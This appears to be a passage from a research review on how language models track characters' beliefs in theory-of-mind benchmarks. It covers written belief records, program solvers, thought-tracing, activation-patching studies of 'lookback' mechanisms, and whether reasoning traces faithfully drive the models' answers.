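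### Forty wrong answers

The researchers then inspected 40 of the full system's wrong answers, 20 from each benchmark. The record was wrong or incomplete in 13 cases. In the other 27 it was correct, but GPT-4o reasoned incorrectly about beliefs or counterfactuals (what a character would have done under other circumstances).

In one of the 13, David walks to the fourth kitchen cabinet, opens it and closes it. The model had listed the cabinet as a location, like a room, so the program rejected the action of opening it. The record therefore omitted what David saw, and GPT-4o had too little information to infer what he was looking for.

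In one of the 27, Karen opens and closes a fridge, then a microwave that contains a bag of chips. The question is whether she is more likely looking for chips or a remote control. The record correctly lists the chips among the things she has seen. GPT-4o wrote that leaving them there "suggests she might be looking for something else", but chose the chips anyway because nothing she did pointed to a remote control. The official answer is the remote control, since a person who wanted the chips would probably have taken them.

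These 27 cases are the most direct evidence in this area that a correct record does not guarantee a matching answer. Someone checked the record behind each wrong answer, so misreading the story can't explain these errors. The evidence from the SimpleToM experiments with reminders came from overall accuracy, not from inspecting individual failures. GPT-4o answered about 12% of questions wrongly with the full system. If the 40 wrong answers that were checked are typical, about 8% of all its answers were wrong despite a correct record. But the sample is small, and the share of wrong answers that had a correct record could plausibly be from about 52% to 80%.

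Even so, the finding is about a record that the system supplied in the prompt. GPT-4o translated the story, but a program computed the states, and GPT-4o may treat such a list differently from a chain of beliefs it wrote itself. In Karen's case, GPT-4o's own reasoning came after the record and contained the mistake, so that reasoning may have been faithful.

The record also leaves room for interpretation, because the fact that Karen saw the chips does not logically settle what she wanted. Given this, and that GPT-4o outscored people on MMToM-QA overall, some of the official answers may be debatable. A record that stated beliefs outright would make the test stricter, because a wrong answer would contradict a line in the prompt.

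### Letting a program read the record

HopTrace, a method from You and colleagues, comes closer to testing a model on its own record. The model reads the story once and writes a list of entries, each stating where the object was, who learned this, and who knew they had learned it. A program then answers the question from the list.

Suppose Sally and Anne both see milk in the fridge, and Anne later moves it to the pantry while Sally secretly watches. The first record covers both characters jointly. The second covers what Sally knows about Anne, but not what Anne knows about Sally. To find where Anne thinks Sally thinks the milk is, the program uses the latest record that covers Anne's view of Sally. This is the first record, so the answer is the fridge.

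HopTrace's program takes only the written record as input, so its answer depends on that record by design. On the 500 HopToM questions told as narratives, HopTrace averaged 76.6% accuracy across four current models, against about 55% for each of three prompting methods. With thinking mode on, HopTrace raised accuracy on fifth-order questions from 57.9% to 85.8%. The remaining errors come from the records. On 90 questions tested with both kinds of record, the program scored 73.1% with the model's records and 100% with correct ones.

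You et al. also had the models, instead of the program, read the records. Average accuracy fell by 20.4 points. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program, but the other two models did much worse. The table shows the results for all 900 narrative questions, including easier controls, and its last column combines the published scores for the two kinds of question.

| Model | Answers directly from the story (%) | Model reads the records (%) | Program reads the records (%) |
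|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 | 29.2 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 34.4 | 71.4 |

For at least 43% of the questions, then, the program got the right answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's records but the model got a wrong one. The model did slightly better without the records. A program can occasionally get a right answer from a wrong record, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The two strongest models could use the records, so the failure is not general. It may be partly due to trouble with the notation, which is much less familiar than a trace in ordinary English.

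### Keeping several guesses about a character's mind

Logic and planning rules work well when an event has a definite effect on what someone knows, but less well when a reader has to guess a character's thoughts from behaviour. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases called thought-tracing. It keeps four guesses about the character's mind, written in ordinary language, and updates them as the story goes on.

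At each step, a language model first notes what the character perceived and extends each guess accordingly. It then rates how likely the character's next action would be if the guess were true:

weight of a guess = probability of the action, given that guess and the story so far

The model picks one of six ratings, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", and the method rescales the weights to add up to 1. Four guesses rated 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have weights of about 0.38, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.04. When a few guesses have most of the weight, the method draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights, so unlikely guesses tend to drop out. If the guesses become too similar, the model rephrases them. Finally, it summarises the guesses at each step and inserts the summaries into the story.

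The method builds the record without using the question, so the record can't be tailored to a particular answer. A model then answers the question with the record in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of FANToM conversations for which each model answered every question correctly.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | With traced thoughts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
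| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 17.0 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 32.1 |

Qwen gained almost nothing from the traced thoughts in its prompt until it also reasoned step by step. But on the reworded version of ToMi, Gemini's score fell from 74.3% with the traced thoughts alone to 61.5% when it reasoned from them before answering.

Removing the notes on what the character perceived lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the reworded ToMi by 16.2 points, while giving all guesses equal weight lowered it by only 4.2. The answers therefore depended on something in the record, but these changes lower the record's overall quality and do not test whether a model follows one particular belief.

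On MMToM-QA, Kim and colleagues found the same mistake GPT-4o made about Karen. When a character kept seeing an object without taking it, models often guessed that the character was looking for it. This mistake is part of the record in thought-tracing, where the record includes guesses about goals, but in PDDL-MIND it counts as faulty reasoning from a correct record. The split between 13 wrong records and 27 reasoning errors therefore depends partly on how much a system includes in its record.

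### Starting the trace in someone's shoes

A much simpler method is to prefill the trace, which means writing only its first sentence and letting the model continue. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, prefilled each response with "Let's put ourselves in A's shoes", where A is the character in question. They compared this with prefilling "Let's think step-by-step" on ToMATO and ToMBench, and argue that the new sentence improves accuracy by producing more faithful thoughts.

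To measure faithfulness, they took questions that a model had answered correctly with both openings and gave GPT-4o mini the two responses. They told it to solve the question itself, compare both responses with its own answer, consider their "truthfulness", and decide which was more faithful. The table shows its verdicts alongside the change in accuracy on first-order questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy: step-by-step → shoes (%) | Shoes more faithful (%) | Tie (%) | Step-by-step more faithful (%) |
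|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ToMATO | 65.1 → 67.6 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMATO | 64.0 → 67.5 | 18.2 | 67.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMATO | 80.0 → 83.1 | 11.3 | 79.5 | 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B | ToMBench | 48.1 → 52.1 | 25.6 | 53.9 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMBench | 54.6 → 59.2 | 19.2 | 66.8 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMBench | 61.3 → 68.0 | 9.5 | 78.0 | 12.5 |

Most comparisons were ties, and the judge's preference for the new opening was small. Accuracy rose most in the one row where the judge preferred the old opening. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that something other than faithfulness may contribute to the gains.

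The larger problem is that the judge was told to check whether the reasoning was true, not whether the answer depended on it. Shinoda and colleagues also report that the judge tended to prefer the new opening on the types of question where it raised accuracy more. That pattern would appear if the new opening made models reason more accurately about some types of question, whether or not their answers depended on the reasoning. The comparison also includes only questions where both answers were right, so it leaves out cases where sound reasoning precedes a wrong answer.

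Their printed example of an unfaithful thought is one of those cases. In Llama 3 8B's trace, Ethan thinks his friend Liam is concerned, but the model's answer is the option in which Liam is empathetic and perhaps frustrated, not the one that mentions concern. This may be a failure of trace–answer agreement, but that is debatable because the trace goes on to give reasons for the chosen option.

The prefilled sentence is a small intervention on the trace, and it changed many answers. Some of that effect may have little to do with perspective-taking. Replacing the character's name with "others" lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ToMATO from 62.8% to 29.4%. The wording "in shoes of others" lowered it to 16.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model was probably often failing to give a readable answer, so a good opening may help partly by getting the model to finish in the right format.

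### Gold beliefs from programs and from people

Several of these systems need a program that computes what each character should believe, and such programs can produce far more gold beliefs than people can. If Wu and colleagues' generated stories are typically as long as the 16-line example in their prompt, their 20,000 questions have over 300,000 labelled steps. Nickel and colleagues' hand-annotated dataset has 68 tasks.

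The labels follow the program's rules, but people may not agree with those rules. In the 16-line example, Chloe leaves a room while some celery is in a green bucket, and Liam then moves it. Later, everyone gathers in another room, where Liam announces that the celery is in a white bathtub. The prompt states that speakers expect their listeners to believe them. Owen heard the announcement, so he could reasonably conclude that Liam now thinks Chloe believes it. The question is where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is. The official answer is still the green bucket, because another rule limits the effect of public claims to first- and second-order beliefs. The program allows only one answer to this ambiguous question, so a trace that took the more natural view would count as wrong. Human annotators could accept both answers.

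Programs can also give different answers to the same question. When You and colleagues ran their own solver on ToMi, its answers matched the official ones on all 550 questions that require theory of mind, but on only 68.0% of the 1,448 that don't. They attribute the mismatches to errors in the official answers that other researchers had already reported. On ExploreToM's location questions, the solver's answers matched 98.5% of the time.

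Stories written by a language model are more varied, but their gold answers are less certain. Kim and colleagues asked 510 people to check 600 scenarios from BigToM, a benchmark of model-written stories about everyday life, and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed.

Program-generated stories are also less natural because every event needs a rule behind it. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* gives the verb "hide" as an example of what such rules miss, since understanding it can require knowing how much a character minds being found out. People can write stories that depend on such knowledge, but natural writing doesn't guarantee difficult belief questions. You et al. also examined MoToMQA, a set of seven hand-written stories with true-or-false statements about them. For 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three levels of belief, the story stated the nested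 mental state outright.

Some researchers combine the methods. For HopToM, You and colleagues planned who would learn what, then turned each plan into a story and a dialogue, and checked the main questions by hand. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) uses ToMATO's method of recording models' hidden thoughts as they converse, but plans the changes of belief in advance. A tracker records first- and second-order beliefs at every turn. The six models tested were good at inferring what a speaker currently believed, but much worse at recalling what the speaker had believed before a change. A gold record that includes earlier beliefs can expose that weakness, which a question about the final belief would miss. The conversations are closer to ordinary speech than a Hi-ToM story, but a language model checks whether each planned change appears in the text, so its mistakes can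 end up in the gold record.

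## How models track beliefs internally

A language model that answers a belief question without writing a trace or being given a record has to work out the belief in its internal states. Two groups of researchers have altered or blocked parts of this process to see how it works. In short stories, the models labelled characters and objects by order of appearance and used the labels to look up the answer. On nested questions, the models seemed to go straight to one piece of evidence instead of working through the chain of beliefs. The models wrote no trace in either study, so the results describe only how models answer directly.

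### Activation patching

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that the model's layers update in turn (Llama-3-70B has 80 layers). Through a process called attention, a token's state can draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token's state determines the next token.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies it to stories like one in which Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model answers "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. If David replaces Bob in the story, the model answers "unknown" to the same question, because Bob is not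 in it. Copying the state at "Bob" from the first run into David's place in the second can change the answer to "beer", so the copied state must carry information that the answer depends on.

Researchers can also predict what a patch should do if their theory of the model is right, then count how often it does:

intervention accuracy = patched runs that give the predicted answer / all patched runs

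A probe can show that a model's internal state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which Zhu and colleagues trained probes to read a character's belief from the internal states of two 7-billion-parameter models, then pushed those states in the directions the probes had found. This changed the models' performance on belief tasks, including tasks the probes had not been trained on. The result suggests that the belief information affected the answers, but it doesn't show how the models arrived at that information.

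Patching has limits too. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that its results depend on the prompts and measures used, and that a successful patch shows a causal contribution in one setup, not a model's complete algorithm.

### How the model finds the beer

Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers these questions with "lookbacks", which work like cloakroom tickets. The model makes two copies of a label, keeping one with the stored information and putting the other where it will need that information. When the two copies match, the model retrieves the information. For the question about Bob and the bottle, the process has four steps.

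1. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. These labels are called ordering IDs.
2. The state at "beer" collects the labels "first character" and "first object", alongside its own label, "first drink". The state at "coffee" collects the corresponding second labels.
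3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the last token receives "first character" and "first object". These match the labels at "beer", and the model retrieves "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. "First drink" now serves as a ticket itself. It matches the label at "beer", and the model retrieves the word. This is the answer lookback.

If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the labels are "first character" and "second object". Neither drink has that pair of labels, and the model answers "unknown". The published pseudocode has no step that turns a failed match into "unknown", but the patching results fit that explanation. When the researchers changed the character label in such a question so that the pair matched, the model named a drink.

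The most persuasive experiment tests the fourth step. In one version of the story, the model answers "coffee", the second drink, when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In another version, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the model's state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story.

| Layers patched | Answer in the coffee story | What the copied state seems to carry |
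|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | the label "first drink" |
| After 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

"Beer" appears, though it is not the answer in either run, because the copied state points to the first drink, which is beer in the coffee story. If the patch had carried the word itself, the model would have output "tea", as it did in all 80 cases when patched after layer 56. The model therefore seems to replace the label "first drink" with the word between layers 52 and 56.

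The researchers also used patches to test the earlier steps. Swapping the labels stored at the two drinks made the model choose the other drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38. Swapping the labels at the characters and objects had the same effect at layers 20 to 34, but only if the researchers held the states at the drinks fixed. When those states could change, the answer mostly stayed the same, as the theory predicts, because both copies of each label change together and still match.

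Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how it gets answers right and don't explain its mistakes. The model answers about 95% of such questions correctly.

### When Bob can see what Carla does

These steps are not specific to belief, since the same lookup would find the same answer to "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" and "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Belief matters more when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob then knows that the cup contains coffee, although he did not fill it.

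Prakash and colleagues argue that the model handles this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence and sends another to the words of the question. When the copies match, the model retrieves information about the character Bob can see, probably Carla's ordering label. A question about Bob and the cup would then also carry "second character", which together with "second object" matches the labels at "coffee". The model thus includes Carla's action in what it attributes to Bob.

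To test this, the researchers copied states from stories in which the character could see the other's actions into stories in which the character could not.

| Where they copied the states | Layers at which "unknown" changed to a drink |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer only | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two patches worked only when applied together. A lookup would produce this pattern, because replacing only one copy of a label leaves the two copies mismatched.

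It is less certain what the model retrieves, because with only two characters it would give the same answer whether it retrieved "Carla's label" or a general signal that Bob has seen everything. The researchers also stopped the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, and the patches then worked less often. This fits the idea that the sentence gathers information about Carla, but does not show which information. The researchers describe this part of their account as speculation.

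### False beliefs and larger casts

The main experiments concern ignorance rather than false belief, because no one in the restaurant stories is mistaken. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, and the prompt itself explains that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing. To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, where they could repeat only some of the tests. Compared with the restaurant stories, the layers were similar (33 to 51 for the answer's label and after 59 for the word itself), but the labels occupied different parts of the internal state. The model may use the same kind of procedure in both sets of stories without having one general belief tracker.

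Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern on the restaurant stories. With three characters who could not see one another, Qwen still used the binding and answer lookbacks. When characters could see one another, none of the three models solved the three-character stories consistently, so the step that updates one character's belief from another's actions has been tested only with two characters.

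Order of appearance may also become less reliable as a story grows. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies how lookup by position fails when a text introduces more groups of related things, and proposes that models have two other methods. One finds the group that contains the name in the question, and the other points directly to the answer word. A model might need all three methods for a Hi-ToM story with five characters and several containers.

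### Which evidence a nested answer uses

As described earlier, when Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B got nested HopToM questions wrong, they often answered a shallower question instead, using the evidence for that question. You and colleagues also tested correct answers by hiding paragraphs in the same way and measuring how far the answer's log-probability fell, in nats. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

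| Hidden paragraph | Gemma's drop (nats) | Qwen's drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The one that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| One that settles a shorter chain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All that settle shorter chains | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| The same number of random paragraphs | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Hiding the decisive paragraph made Qwen's answer about 180,000 times less probable, while hiding the paragraph that was decisive for a shorter chain hardly changed the probability. The models seem to have used the evidence for the full question directly, without first answering the shallower ones. But the intervention hides a paragraph only from the question and answer, so its information could still reach them through later parts of the story.

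Both models also rarely answered correctly when no shortcut was available. On second- to fifth-order questions, they scored about 10% when every simpler answer, such as the answer to a shorter chain or the object's real location, was wrong. When one of those answers was right, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen 56%.

The researchers then patched pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" and the same question with Dan in place of Ben. Whichever of the three names changed, information about that person moved from their name to the last token at similar layers. Patching the other names had little effect. If the model worked through the chain name by name, information about Amy should reach Ben's name and then Carol's before it reaches the last token.

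This evidence is weaker than it looks, because three of the six combinations of a changed name and a patched name could not have shown an effect. A model's state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so changing Carol's name cannot affect the states at "Amy" or "Ben", which come earlier. In two of the other three combinations, where the first name was changed and a later one was patched, the researchers did find a weak signal. They acknowledge that the models may form intermediate nested beliefs that these patches missed.

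### Why HopTrace does not follow the chain

HopTrace has a model write down who learned what and who knew about it, then leaves the lookup to a program. Its benefit depends on how deeply the beliefs are nested. The table compares HopTrace with the best of three prompting methods at each order of nesting, averaged over four current models on HopToM's narratives.

| Order | Best prompting method (%) | HopTrace (%) |
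|---|---|---|
| First | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| Second | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Third | 49.8 | 72.8 |
| Fourth | 48.3 | 70.3 |
| Fifth | 42.5 | 81.0 |

HopTrace also uses only about 4,200 tokens to answer nine questions about a story, while two of the prompting methods use about 86,000 and 165,000 to answer five. With the models' thinking turned off, HopTrace raised Gemma's accuracy on the whole benchmark from 33.2% to 67.7% and Qwen's from 25.3% to 38.7%. Qwen gained less because its records often left out who had secretly watched an event or only seemed to have seen it.

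The higher score at fifth order is odd because the questions should be harder. The answer to a fifth-order question tends to lie in one of the story's earliest events, which You et al. suggest could help models that answer directly. It might help HopTrace too, because a record that omits later details would leave the program with an early event that everyone saw.

The program's search is less intuitive than the records. Suppose Bob and Carla both see coffee in a cup, and Carla later replaces it with tea while Bob secretly watches. Carla thinks Bob believes the cup contains coffee, because it held coffee in the last event that she knows he saw. Working through the problem one person at a time is natural but gives the wrong answer. Carla last saw tea, and Bob had also seen tea by then, so this method gives tea even though Carla does not know that Bob was watching.

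HopTrace avoids the mistake by searching for the whole phrase "Carla thinks Bob thinks" at once. Making it go one person at a time instead lowered average accuracy by 39.9 points, more than any other change tested. Recording only who was present, and not who knew about whose observations, lowered accuracy by 23.5 points.

The program also prints a trace with each answer. The trace lists the event that determines what Carla thinks, then the event that determines what Carla thinks Bob thinks, and so on. But the program finds each event separately and takes its answer only from the last one, so the earlier lines of the trace can all be correct without affecting the answer.

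### What this means for a written trace

A model's own trace could have the same flaw. When asked about Carla and Bob, a model might write out Carla's view, then Bob's view within it, and conclude "coffee". If the model uses a single lookup when it answers without a trace, the trace describes a different procedure.

The trace could still be faithful. Once the model has written "Carla does not know that Bob was watching", it can draw on that sentence, and the lookup could end at a word in the trace instead of one in the story. Writing out the steps would then have replaced the direct procedure. But the model could also take its answer from the story and ignore the trace. The lookback and HopToM experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because they involved no traces.

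### Attempts to read beliefs during a trace

Exploratory experiments from 2024, reported in 2025, tried to track a model's beliefs through its chain of thought. Here, "beliefs" means the model's own expectation of its final answer, not the beliefs of a character. The experiments tested Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Chain of thought raised the largest model's accuracy on these questions from 49.3% to 81.2%.

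When the models had answered correctly, restarting them from almost any point in the trace led to the same answer. But they did poorly when asked to answer immediately. Even 60% to 80% of the way through the trace, most did little better than at the start. Linear probes were close to chance until the models calculated the answer in the trace.

The probes may have had nothing to find, since a small model may have no expectation about the result of a sum with several steps until it has written out the working. In that case, the model did use the trace to reach its answer, as it appeared to. The method was also flawed because the probes learned to predict the final answer from every point in the trace, which is the wrong target if a model changes course halfway. Training them to predict the answers models gave when interrupted looked more promising, but most of that signal came from the models'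 preference for certain answer letters. None of the models had been trained to reason, and probe results from Li and colleagues suggest that larger reasoning models do settle on an answer early.

Another approach is to train a model to write beliefs down and measure the effect. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on generated stories of 20 actions, using different kinds of reasoning trace.

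| What the trace contains | Accuracy (%) | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Every event, each followed by the current facts and beliefs | 86.6 | 852 |
| Only the sentences relevant to the answer | 69.4 | 38 |
| Every event and the change it caused, but no running record | 43.8 | 648 |

The length of the trace alone does not explain the benefit. When the model wrote out the beliefs less often, its accuracy fell towards that of a model trained to answer without a trace. In a separate task with equations, Nadgir and colleagues replaced an intermediate equation with one from another problem. Models trained to write an equation after every step tended to solve the inserted one, so their answers depended on the trace's content. The researchers did not replace a character's belief in this way or measure the models' internal beliefs on the stories.

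No published study appears to have compared internal, stated and gold beliefs on the same belief stories. In the closest work, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. The grid has no other characters, so the beliefs are about the model's own position and surroundings. The researchers knew the true state, estimated the model's beliefs with probes, asked it separately what it believed, and recorded what it did.

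The model's reports about the grid had little connection with changes in its preferred action. They were 82.8% accurate before it settled on an action and 83.0% afterwards. Its preferred action changed 682 times during reasoning, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of six reports becoming right or wrong. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it. This resembles the SimpleToM results, where models correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mould but predicted that she would report it.

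The internal beliefs are harder to interpret. After reasoning, the probes were worse at reading the model's position (13.1% accuracy, down from 34.8%), yet its actions seemed to fit the decoded beliefs better. Okcu and colleagues measured the fit as follows:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action, given the decoded belief − expected value of the chosen action

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. But the researchers had to infer from the model's actions how much it valued each outcome. Their estimates correctly predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. They also fitted the two sets of values separately, so the smaller gap may partly reflect a different scale.

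Their interventions give clearer results. When they combined the view of the grid from one decision with the beginning of a trace from another, the model favoured the trace's action, giving it a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the action that belonged to the grid shown. This happened even with only the first tenth of the trace. Editing internal states had much less effect. Pushing them towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push, and replacing the whole state of the last 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at best. The text of the trace therefore strongly affected the model's actions, even though changes in its reported beliefs explained few of the changes in its decisions.
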